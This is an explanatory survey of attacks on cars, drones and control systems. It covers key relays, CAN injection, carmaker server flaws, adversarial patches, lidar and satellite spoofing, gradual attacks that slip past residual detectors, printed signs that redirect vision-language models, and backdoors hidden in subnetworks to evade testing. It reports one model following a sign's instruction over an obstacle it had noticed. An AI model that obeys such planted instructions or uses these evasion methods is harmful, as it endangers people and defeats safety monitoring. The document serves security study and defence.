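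Early remote keys sent the same code every time, so a thief could record one press of the button and play it back later. Carmakers stopped this with rolling codes. The key and the car keep matching counters and derive a new code at each press, and the car rejects any code it has already accepted. But this check doesn't establish that the owner has just sent the code. In an attack known as RollJam, the thief blocks a code on its way to the car and keeps a copy, which remains valid because the car never received it.

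The cryptography behind the codes was often weak as well. The DST40 chip, which many cars used to check the key before starting, had a secret of only 40 bits. That allows about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. Its successor, DST80, had an 80-bit secret, with about a trillion times as many possibilities. *My Other Car Is Your Car: Compromising the Tesla Model X Keyless Entry System* recounts how researchers found that Toyota, Kia and Hyundai had generated the longer secrets in a predictable way, so much of the extra length gave no protection. Some makers were still selling cars with DST40 chips years after researchers had broken them.

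Passive keys unlock the car while they stay in the owner's pocket. The car sends out a weak radio challenge, and the key answers with the correct encrypted reply. Designers assumed that any key that received the challenge must be close by. In a relay attack, two devices pass the challenge from the car to a key that is farther away, such as inside the owner's house, and pass the reply back. No cipher can prevent this, because the reply comes from the real key. *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) demonstrated the attack on 10 models from eight manufacturers.

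One safeguard is to block the key's signal or switch it off. Owners can keep the key in a metal box, and some makers supply keys with a motion sensor that turns off the signal after a few minutes without movement. These measures protect a key left at home, but not one in the pocket of somebody walking round a shop.

Ultra-wideband keys address the assumption itself, by measuring distance instead of inferring it from whether a signal gets through. If the car's challenge and the key's reply take a total time $t$, and the key needs a known time $t_k$ to respond, then the distance between them is at most

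$$d = \frac{c\,(t - t_k)}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A key one metre away adds about 7 nanoseconds of travel time, and a key 30 metres away adds about 200. A relay can lengthen the journey but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so honest timing exposes it. BMW announced keys of this kind in 2021 and promised that they would resist relay attacks. Bianchi and colleagues are more cautious and think that the newer technologies reduce such attacks without ruling them out. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot fake an early reply, which depends on the design.

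In *CAN Injection*, Tindell (2023) investigated the theft of a Toyota RAV4 belonging to a fellow security researcher, Ian Tabor, and found that the thieves had bypassed the key system altogether. They reached the CAN bus through wiring outside the locked cabin and sent a forged message that a valid key was present, which the car's other units accepted. Tindell, chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs, presents this method as a direct response to the metal boxes and sleeping keys. In his account, relay theft had stopped paying and the thieves did not want to give up stealing cars.

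MITRE's *CVE-2023-29389* (2023), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, confirms that criminals had used the method on the RAV4 by July 2022. The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* reports that Tabor found devices for sale online, for up to $5,400, that sellers said worked on more than a dozen makes. A thief who buys one does not need to understand CAN. These thefts make the argument that physical access makes an attack uninteresting much weaker, because a thief, unlike a saboteur, wants the car to work.

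Tindell's *The CAN Injection attack* proposes authenticating messages as a lasting repair, so that a control unit would act only on those carrying proof of who sent them. Software updates could add this to many existing cars. But every unit would then need secret keys, which are difficult to manage because somebody has to create, distribute and store them, and replace them when a garage fits a new part. Extra alarms may not solve the problem either, since one dealer-installed anti-theft system has left at least 2.2 million cars easier to unlock, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* (2026).

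### The maker's servers

Once owners could unlock and start their cars from a phone, the maker's servers became another way in. The phone sends its request to a server, which sends the command to the car. An attacker who takes over the server does not have to go near the car or know anything about its electronics.

*Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* (Curry, 2023) describes how a group of friends spent a few months looking for security flaws at car companies. At Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura, they could lock, unlock, locate and start a car using only its vehicle identification number. The makers fixed those flaws, but in 2024 a group including Sam Curry found different ones at Kia that took half a minute to exploit and required only a licence plate (Yang and Cheng, 2024, *Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control*).

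In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah looked for flaws in Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. They started with the owners' app, but its permission checks worked. They then looked for a website that Subaru's staff used, which they expected to have wider powers, and found one. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could set a new password for that employee's account. The site also had a second login step, but enforced it only with a box on the screen. They removed the box in their own browser and got in without completing the step.

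The stolen staff account gave the researchers access to practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could lock, unlock, start and stop the cars, and read a year of each car's location history, accurate to five metres. They tested this on a consenting friend's car, and the friend received no notice that someone had added a new user or unlocked the doors. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the report, and nobody had exploited it maliciously, according to Curry (2025), in *Hacking Subaru*. Curry was less optimistic about the design, because staff need broad access for their ordinary work, so an attacker who steals one account can reach almost everything.

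In the pair's latest case, from early 2026, two carmakers that they agreed not to name used the same supplier's product to manage customer logins. A web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a server, protected the administration pages and at first kept the researchers out. But it let through requests for ordinary files such as pictures, and the researchers found a request that led to the administration page but that the firewall classed as harmless. Behind the firewall, the administrator's name and password were both still the default, "admin", as Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with "admin" password* (2026) reported.

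At one of the makers, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for unprotected pages, and then found that the Australian service let users skip the second login step (Tom's Hardware, *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, 2026). They suspected that the company had installed the firewall because the systems behind it were in such poor shape. If so, the firewall delayed attackers, but nobody used that time to change the password.

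Shah and Curry could unlock the doors, start and stop the engine, sound the horn, flash the lights and track the car. An owner standing beside a test vehicle confirmed that it obeyed. They did not gain control of the steering or brakes, in this case or at Subaru, because they had only the commands that the maker had built for the app. That limit gives substantial protection, but the maker chose it and could change it. It would not hold if the compromised server also sent out driving software, unless the car checked that software independently.

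Both carmakers fixed the flaw about two hours after the report. They could do this because it was on machines they ran themselves, and no owner had to install anything.

### Radios that still lead to the steering

Repairs inside the car have been much slower. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reported that researchers from the firm PCAutomotive had broken into a 2020 Nissan Leaf through the Bluetooth function of its entertainment system. From there they reached the internal network and set up a lasting connection over the mobile network. They could then remotely operate the doors, windows, mirrors and lights, and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. They first contacted Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024 but declined to describe its countermeasures.

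The Leaf is the most worrying case since the Jeep. Checkoway and colleagues showed in 2011 that Bluetooth was one way into a car, and nine years later a new car still had a path from Bluetooth to the steering. The case also supports Miller and Valasek's warning about finding another wireless route, though this one was in a different make of car.

Volkswagen took 18 months to fix the flaws that the firm PCA Cyber Security used to break into an ID.4. The firm got in through Bluetooth and found an administrator account with no password. It could then turn up the heating, run the wipers, open the sunroof, track the car's location and record a conversation inside it. Volkswagen said that its customers' safety had never been at risk. That is defensible for the steering and brakes, which the demonstration did not reach. An attacker would also have to be within Bluetooth range and get the driver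 or the car to accept a pairing. But hundreds of thousands of cars needed the update, and Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* (2026) quoted the researchers' complaint that carmakers were too slow now that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws.

Many flaws remain to be found. At Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, a three-day contest in Tokyo, organisers paid $1,047,000 for 76 zero-days, meaning vulnerabilities for which the maker has no fix yet. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, lists the 13 successful entries from the last day. All were against entertainment units and electric-car chargers, and none involved taking control of a moving car. Seven used at least one flaw that someone else had already found, which suggests that some of the flaws are fairly easy to find and that a criminal might find them too.

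### What the vulnerability counts show

Several of these cases suggest that the weak points have moved from the car to the software around it. Basu and Staron (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*. They searched the US national vulnerability database for entries about cars, removed the false matches by hand, and sorted the remaining 1,663 by the part of the system affected. Their yearly counts are below, with some of the smaller categories combined:

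| Where the flaw was | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chips and their software | 134 | 334 | 226 | 209 | 95 | 22 | 1 |
| Control units | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 20 |
| Entertainment, telematics and sensors | 20 | 12 | 21 | 24 | 38 | 40 | 15 |
| Outside applications (phone apps, charging, rental) | 9 | 3 | 11 | 41 | 77 | 53 | 38 |
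| Makers' and suppliers' own software | 10 | 8 | 23 | 17 | 15 | 41 | 41 |
| Communication links | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

In-car parts accounted for 89% of the flaws in 2018 and 31% in 2024. The kinds of programming error changed accordingly, from memory-handling mistakes typical of embedded chips to mistakes typical of websites. A later study by Srijita Basu and colleagues, covering 413 vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024, found a similar shift. The share in phone apps, web services and the cloud had nearly tripled compared with a decade earlier, the Polish magazine CHIP reported.

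The shift is probably real, but the table does not show that cars have become safer. Nearly all the fall is in the chip row, which was high partly because of a burst of reports about Qualcomm chips. Excluding chips, the yearly total rose from 41 in 2018 to 152 in 2023. Flaws in control units, the parts closest to the brakes and steering, also increased.

Other counts of chip flaws differ. Trend Micro's *Rising Security Weaknesses in the Automotive Industry* found that chips still had the largest share of flaws in the first half of 2023, whereas Basu and Staron recorded only 22 chip flaws in the whole year. The security firms may have sorted the entries differently. VicOne's *Shifting Gears* (2025) reports that 83% of flaws over a decade were on board the vehicle. This does not necessarily contradict the shift, because a long average can hide a recent change. Basu and Staron's own figure for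 all seven years together is about 75%.

A more basic problem with all such counts is that they reflect where people looked for flaws. A flaw in a website is cheaper to find than one in a steering unit because researchers don't have to buy a car.

### UN Regulation 155

In much of the world, UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving a vehicle for sale. The European Union has applied it to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use the UN's approval system, so the regulation does not apply there.

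The regulation first requires a maker to show that it has a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after sale, and that addresses risks from suppliers. The maker must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks, put proportionate safeguards in place and tested them. An annex lists threats to consider, including attacks on the maker's servers, forged messages and corrupted updates. Makers must also be able to detect attacks, keep data for investigating them, and report to the authorities at least once a year.

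On paper, the regulation answers most of the researchers' complaints. It makes the carmaker responsible for the connections between suppliers' parts, and it requires the detection that the Jeep lacked. But it mostly lets the carmaker choose the safeguards, so it does not require every car to authenticate messages on its CAN bus. It also sets no fixed deadline for repairs, which must come within a "reasonable timeframe". The authorities decide whether 18 months is reasonable. The 2020 Leaf and the 2021 RAV4 came out before the European rules took effect, so they are not evidence that the regulation has failed. It is too early to tell how well it works.

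### Did the old attacks stop working?

Some safeguards held. Playing back a fixed code does not work on a car with rolling codes, and the Jeep's repaired software no longer accepts the connections that Miller and Valasek used. The holes at Subaru and the two unnamed makers have been closed. Each repair removed the condition that the attack depended on, and there is no sign that anyone has restored it.

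But fixing one flaw did not protect cars from similar ones. The Jeep fix did nothing for the Leaf, and Kia's server repairs in 2023 did not prevent the different flaws of 2024. Relay theft still works on any car with an ordinary passive key that is awake, and Bianchi and colleagues list it and RollJam among the old attacks that the industry has yet to deal with. Cars stay on the road for many years, so an improvement in new models can leave most existing targets unchanged.

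Car thieves provide the best evidence that a safeguard made attackers change methods. Better keys made one method less profitable, so thieves switched to another that reached the same goal, which fits Cox's description of how threat depends on defence. Even this evidence is mostly Tindell's reading of events, and no one seems to have measured how many thieves switched and how many gave up. Among researchers, Curry went from Subaru's app to its staff website because the app was secure, but convenience and the number of new online features probably did as much to turn researchers in general towards servers.

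CAN injection lets a thief steal one car at a time, and someone has to stand next to it. A server flaw can expose millions of cars at once, but so far only to the commands in an app. The Jeep attack was worse than either because it could reach many cars and gave some control over their movement. Makers have since made such attacks harder, at least where they protect the gateway, but the Leaf shows that they are still possible.

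There seems to be no confirmed case of a criminal hacking into the steering or brakes of a moving car. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no attacks outside the laboratory in 2011. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no real-world remote hack of its vehicles (Carrier Management, 2015). Trend Micro knew of no criminal use of the attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2023. Criminals have instead exploited cars' electronics to steal parked vehicles or extort money. Upstream's *When Grey-Market Loopholes Leave Cars Open to Ransom* describes owners who lost control of the phone number linked to their car's account and had to pay to get back in.

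This absence is only partly reassuring. Miller wrote that the Jeep attack left almost no forensic evidence, so investigators might have mistaken a similar attack for a mechanical fault or driver error. Still, if such attacks were at all common, someone would probably have noticed by now. The more likely explanation is that a criminal gains nothing by crashing a stranger's car. But a government or terrorist group might want the crash itself, and might save the method until it could use it on many cars at once.

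## Deceiving the AI's sensors and instructions

The car attacks described so far put a false message into a network, a server or a radio link. An attacker can also deceive the machine through its sensors without tampering with its electronics, and logins, firewalls and code signatures do nothing to prevent this.

### Pictures designed to be misread

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in a way chosen to make a model err. Suppose a model $f$ receives a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the error as large as possible:

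$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. In a digital picture it can be too small for a person to notice.

Somebody who wants to mislead a passing car cannot edit the pixels in its camera. They have to print a pattern and put it in the street, where the camera will see it from changing distances and angles and in different light. A pattern tuned to a single photograph usually stops working in the next one. The attacker therefore maximises the average error over a whole set $T$ of viewing conditions:

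$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[ L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Each $t$ stands for one combination of distance, angle and light. Burbano and colleagues, whose printed signs the first section described, measured the trade-off on a drone choosing a rooftop to land on. Signs tuned to one view worked 84% of the time in that view and 48% in new ones. Signs tuned to many views worked 73% of the time in those views and 71% in new ones.

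In the best-known physical example, from 2018, a team including Kevin Eykholt designed stickers that hid a stop sign from an image model but left it easy for a person to read. The method, RP2, succeeded 63.5% of the time, but only 18.9% when the team tried it on a different model, according to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered speed-limit signs that repeatedly misled a commercial car's sign recognition.

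Newer patterns work better against models they weren't designed to fool. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 scale car misled three families of image models 66% to 73% of the time, at various angles and distances. The camouflage worked less often than in simulation, partly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

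### Why most sign attacks failed on commercial cars

An attacker who can't see inside a car's software usually designs the pattern on a public model and hopes that it carries over to the car. Wang and colleagues tested how often it does, using the three published methods that seemed most likely to carry over. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the methods and tried them on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car was which.

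The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, with three drives for each. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, both involving the same car, the attack hid a stop sign on all three drives. Overall, 6.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. One of those papers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but its method failed on all four cars in these tests.

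Part of the explanation may be that the cars remember signs. The researchers held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas a false sign needs to fool the car only once. If the car has $n$ separate chances to read the sign, and the attack works with probability $p$ each time, then

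$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Over 20 camera frames, a hiding attack that works on 90% of frames has only a 12% chance of working on every one, while a false sign that works on just 10% of frames has an 88% chance of working at least once. These calculations treat successive frames as independent, which they are not really, so they show the direction of the effect more than its size. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker who knew the model.

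Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. Most of the patterns probably failed to carry over from the public models.

The study is good evidence that attacks borrowed from the laboratory do not work on most cars. It is weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, because the researchers did not adjust the patterns to the cars after the first failures, and anyone with enough money can buy one of these models to practise on. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons and covered only attacks that hide signs. The cars' memory makes those attacks harder, but it should make attacks that use false signs easier.

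### From a wrong reading to a wrong movement

Misleading one model does not by itself give an attacker control of a car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail without changing the complete driving system's behavior. Tracking software may keep an object in memory after the detector loses it, and the planner may slow the car for other reasons.

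Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example in which an attacker wants to make a car stop. If the car is very cautious, a phantom obstacle in its lane is enough. If its designers have tuned it to keep traffic moving, it changes lanes to avoid the phantom, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. The best attack at any moment therefore depends on what the car is likely to do several steps later and which sensors it will be using by then. The work is still in progress and uses a simplified car, but it suggests that the planner's behaviour affects a car's security, even though nobody designed that behaviour with security in mind.

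A planner that turns camera images directly into trajectories has fewer intermediate steps that could filter out an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested simulated patches against several such planners on recorded drives. For one planner, the share of trajectories that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On the single drive that the paper examines closely, the patches never sent the planners off the road or into oncoming traffic. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a vehicle ahead of the victim displayed a series of patterns to lead the victim towards a destination the attacker chose. This worked on 34 of 39 pairs of routes in simulation, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small physical car.

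The clearest recent test on products that people can buy involved drones. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, studied drones that follow a person. The drone's software draws a box round the person in each image and keeps the box the same size, which normally keeps the distance constant. The team printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the software draw the box round only a small part of it. The drone then flew closer to restore the box to its old size. If the box shrinks to a fraction $s$ of its proper size, a drone that started at distance $d_0$ ends up at

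$$d = s \, d_0$$

With $s = 1/4$, a drone that began 12 metres away would stop at 3 metres. The team's best patterns drew the drone even closer, because the box shrank further as it approached. The control loop therefore amplified the error instead of reducing it.

The researchers made ten flights with each of three commercial drones. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on 60% of flights, but never crashed. The two lighter drones started only about 2 metres away, and the DJI Neo crashed on 60% of flights and the HoverAir X1 on 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the lighter models lack a check the more expensive one has. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, although every design had brought a test drone within net range when the team knew its tracking model. As with the cars, patterns designed on a public model mostly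 did not work on other systems. But an attacker may need only one that does, because the maker sells many copies of the same drone.

### False echoes and false satellites

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. An attacker spoofs a lidar by sending it laser light that it registers as the echo of its own pulse. An echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds too early makes an object seem 10 metres closer than it is.

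An attacker who can predict when a lidar will fire can send a false echo that arrives before the real one, whereas a relay can only delay a car key's reply. Lidars that vary their timing at random should be harder to deceive this way. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, lists what else an attacker has to control, including the number of false points and the shape they form. Moving vehicles are harder targets because the false signal has to keep up with them.

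Attackers can add points to a lidar scan or remove them. The first experiments added a few hundred, enough to create a crude phantom object. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites equipment that altered 99% of the points across 83 degrees of the lidar's view, about 7,000 in all, and a removal attack that erased nearly everything across 80 degrees. A phantom object might make a car brake unnecessarily, but removal is probably more dangerous because it can hide a real object.

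The car also uses lidar to find its position, by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. False points can shift the match, making the position estimate wrong even if the car detects every obstacle. Busy streets used to offer some protection because they contain many real features to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) weakened that protection by moving the false points from scan to scan so that the matching software treats the movement as the car's own.

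Satellite positioning has a similar weakness. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, and an error of one microsecond in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of who sent them. A nearby transmitter can therefore overpower them with counterfeits that make the receiver compute a false position.

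### Combining sensors, and fooling them together

The obvious defence is to use several kinds of sensor, since a sticker has no effect on radar and a false satellite signal has none on a camera. Engineers call this sensor fusion. A common method gives each sensor a weight according to how precise it is. If two sensors give positions $z_1$ and $z_2$ with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the combined estimate is

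$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_1/\sigma_1^2 + z_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose lidar matching is accurate to 0.1 metres and satellite positioning to 1 metre. The satellite reading then gets a weight of about 1%, so an attacker who shifts it by 10 metres moves the combined estimate by only 10 centimetres. But on a featureless road, the lidar's typical error might grow to 1 metre. The weights then become equal, and an attacker who has waited for such a moment can move the estimate by 5 metres with the same false signal and the same equipment.

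An attacker can also get around fusion by fooling the sensors together. A solid object affects both the camera's picture and the lidar's echoes, so an attacker can look for a shape that both models fail to detect. Researchers have made such objects with a 3D printer. Choi and colleagues cite earlier work in which false satellite signals and altered camera and lidar inputs misled even vehicles that combined several sensors. Fusion still makes the attacker's task harder, and it works best when the sensors have as little as possible in common. Sensors that depend on the same visible surface are not fully independent.

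### Checking readings against physics

A car weighing a tonne and a half cannot jump two metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Software that models the machine's motion can predict the next reading and compare it with what arrives. The difference is called the residual:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k, \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_k| > \tau$$

Here $y_k$ is the measured value at step $k$, $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted value and $\tau$ is the alarm threshold. With several sensors, engineers combine the residuals into one number, giving more weight to those that are normally small. The threshold cannot be zero, because even untampered readings contain noise and predictions are never perfect.

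An attacker can exploit that tolerance by falsifying the readings gradually. Suppose a car measures its position across the lane ten times a second, and an alarm sounds if a reading differs from the prediction by more than 10 centimetres. After each reading, the software corrects its estimate by half of the residual. A sudden error of 2 metres would set off the alarm. But if the attacker adds 1 centimetre to the first reading, 2 to the second, and so on, the estimate follows the false readings and the residual never exceeds 2 centimetres. The controller keeps steering to bring the estimated position back to the centre of the lane, so after 20 seconds the car is almost 2 metres off centre and no alarm has sounded.

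ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed how far such a drift can go. If a steady false residual nudges the estimate by $c$ at each step, and a fraction $\lambda$ of any error survives into the next step, then the error after $m$ steps has the size

$$c \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda^j$$

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the machine tends to correct itself and the sum levels off at $c\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. If a tenth of the error dies away at each step, the sum never exceeds $9c$. When $\lambda$ equals 1, the error grows for as long as the attack lasts. This is the case for a car's position in its lane, because nothing in the car's mechanics pulls it back to the centre. The proof covers only linear systems, but engineers can use it to identify the quantities that most need a second, independent measurement.

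Earlier attacks of this sort assumed that the attacker knew the car's equations and the detector's settings. Ud din and colleagues removed that assumption by training a neural network on recordings of normal driving to produce false readings that looked normal but pushed the vehicle as far off course as possible. In a simulated lane change, a small electric vehicle strayed up to 2.51 metres and spent 3.4 seconds outside its lane. The residual alarm sounded on 0.7% of readings during the attack, slightly less than in normal driving. In a second test, which connected real control hardware to a simulated truck, the truck's speed drifted 7.7 km/h from normal without an unusual number of alarms.

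The method assumes an attacker who can read and overwrite messages on the vehicle's internal network, as the Jeep researchers could, so it shows how much protection a physics check gives after other safeguards have failed. An attacker using a laser or radio transmitter outside the car would have much less precise control.

ud din and colleagues also tried five intrusion detectors that other researchers had designed. Two that watched only the falsified signal caught 0.1% of the false readings. Three that compared several signals caught 23% to 28%, and two of these had trained on examples of this very attack. The paper treats all five as evaded, which seems too pessimistic about the last three. They had been set to flag 1% of normal readings, so a rise to about 25% would stand out to any software that counted alarms. The simulated vehicle took 1,000 readings a second, so even normal driving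 would produce about ten false alarms a second at that setting, and no car could stop for each one.

Comparing signals from different sources therefore looks like the most promising form of the check. Nagata and colleagues defended against their own lidar attack by comparing the position from lidar matching with one computed from the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and do not respond to laser light. This detected the attacks and reduced the resulting position error. But inertial estimates drift even without an attack, so the check has to allow some slow disagreement, and an attacker might be able to stay within that allowance.

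The umbrella attack on drones got past similar checks. Xie and colleagues tested it against three published defences that look for inconsistent movement or implausible changes in an object's appearance. They redesigned their patterns to satisfy two of the defences, and the attack's success rate against the most easily fooled tracking model fell only from 79% to 77% with one and 69% with the other. The third defence raised no alarm during the attack, even at settings where it raised one in ordinary flight. Because the box shrank smoothly, each image was consistent with the one before.

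By contrast, *AD²* (2026) tests its detector only against attackers who do not know how it works. The detector looks for interference with a driving camera, such as sound or electromagnetic waves that distort its picture. The paper argues that an attack tailored to the detector would require waves too precise to produce in a noisy street. That may be right, but it has not been tested, and the results on adaptive attackers give reason for caution.

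How quickly a system must act also limits which checks it can use. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a relay that protects a power grid and acts every 4 milliseconds. One way to authenticate a recording is to look for the faint hum of the mains in it, but this needs 15 to 20 seconds of audio. An operator could use this check to verify a spoken command but not to protect the relay. Hatami and colleagues conclude that a detector should not by itself decide what a physical system does, partly because a false alarm can also do harm.

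### Signs that give orders

A physics check offers little help when the attacker lies about what the machine should do instead of where it is. A sign that reads "proceed" breaks no law of motion. The first section gave the best driving results for CHAI, the printed-sign attack by Burbano and colleagues. The full results, for two models, vary a good deal:

| Task | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
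| Drone choosing a safe rooftop (images) | 73% | 66% |
| Drone identifying a police car (images) | 92% | 93% |
| Car choosing a manoeuvre (images) | 82% | 55% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign on the vehicle ahead | 88% | 54% |
| Small robotic vehicle, sign beside the route | 93% | 42% |

Without any sign, GPT-4o made the wrong decision on the robotic vehicle 4% of the time and InternVL2.5 17% of the time. In a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it moved, a sign diverted it to the unsafe rooftop in 92% of runs. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

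The models' explanations show which barrier failed. In one test, GPT-4o noticed the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then advised moving forward, on the grounds that the sign suggested this was safe. It perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign more weight than the obstacle. GPT-4o was usually more vulnerable than InternVL2.5 to signs in scenes that the attackers had not used for practice, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better text recognition.

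These experiments gave the attacker some advantages. The model's decision went straight to the controls, with no separate layer to block a movement towards an obstacle. The attacker knew the model's instructions. GPT-4o is also an old model, and developers have since made language models considerably harder to hijack through text, at least in office tasks. It is uncertain whether that progress carries over to signs in the street.

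A car must be able to obey a temporary sign or a worker directing traffic, so it can't stop the attack by ignoring all written instructions. It also can't require proof of identity from everyone who holds up a sign. Burbano and colleagues suggest that the machine should judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and its task. An attacker may be able to mislead the model that makes this judgment, so a fixed rule against driving into obstacles would still be useful.

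A person giving a robot spoken or typed orders can also attack it by wording them so that its language model carries out something it would normally refuse. Researchers have shown that such jailbreaks can carry over from chatbots to robots, and in 2025 Jones, Robey and colleagues extended the work to models that turn pictures and words directly into movements. A chatbot's refusals concern what it may write, so a robot also needs limits on its speed, force and working area that do not depend on what anyone says to it.

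### A trigger hidden in one subnetwork

The attacks above exploit weaknesses the model already has, but an attacker with access to its training can add new ones, such as a backdoor. A backdoor is a response trained into the model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small mark on a road sign. The attacker may have to get into a computer to plant the backdoor, but it can be a supplier's computer, long before the car exists. Afterwards, the trigger reaches the model through the camera, like anything else in view.

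Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, hid a backdoor in a supernet, a large network containing many smaller ones that share weights. A supernet may contain up to $10^{19}$ of these subnetworks. A car could switch between them as conditions change, using a slow and accurate one in a storm and a faster one on a clear day.

Sharing weights should make an ordinary backdoor easier to find. When the researchers planted one, it spread to practically every subnetwork, so a defender could have found it by testing almost any of them. VillainNet's training method confines the harmful behaviour to a target subnetwork and its closest relatives by penalising it elsewhere. The trigger worked about 99% of the time on the target, while most of the other subnetworks behaved normally.

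A defender who tests subnetworks at random would need to try 66 on average to find an affected one, and up to 250 for the most narrowly aimed attacks. This is the source of the claim that checking costs 66 times as much. An average of 66 implies that about 1 subnetwork in 66 reveals the backdoor. Even after 66 random tests, the chance of having missed it is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{66}\right)^{66} \approx 37\%$$

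Reducing that chance to 5% would take almost 200 tests.

Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, described attackers taking control of a taxi and holding its passengers hostage. But the experiments only measured whether the model mislabeled images from two standard collections, one of them of traffic signs. They involved no vehicle, and a wrong label may not lead to a dangerous movement, as the sign tests on commercial cars showed.

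The announcement also calls the extra checking infeasible, which is debatable. A company that tests a model once per release might well accept a 66-fold increase in one part of its testing to protect thousands of cars. It could also restrict the car to a short list of subnetworks and test each one. Neither measure would help if the test failed to recognise the backdoor in the subnetwork that contains it, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may struggle to recognise a backdoor even in an ordinary model.

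## Attacks on power, water and industrial plants

Most known car hackers are researchers and thieves, but governments seem to be behind many of the attacks on power stations, waterworks and factories. Some of these attacks have stopped or broken equipment.

Nearly all the targets were conventional automation, and nobody has reported a learned model running the pumps, breakers or turbines in any of these plants. The attacks still matter for AI because its decisions would have to pass through the same controllers. If a water utility used a model to schedule its pumps, the model would read tank levels from the PLCs and send its commands back through them. An attacker who had reprogrammed a PLC could give the model false levels or discard its commands, however good the model was.

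### Stuxnet, Ukraine and Triton

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept its control network disconnected from the internet to protect it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, still got in, probably on USB sticks or laptops that people carried into the plant. Isolation doesn't close this route, because staff and contractors still have to bring in files and maintain the equipment.

The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed the Siemens programmable logic controllers that set the speed of uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It ran the centrifuges too fast and then too slowly while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. The screens failed as a safeguard because all their information came from the compromised controllers. Checking the same data against a physical model would probably have failed too, since the recorded readings would have matched the model's predictions for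 normal operation. A vibration sensor with its own display might have revealed the attack.

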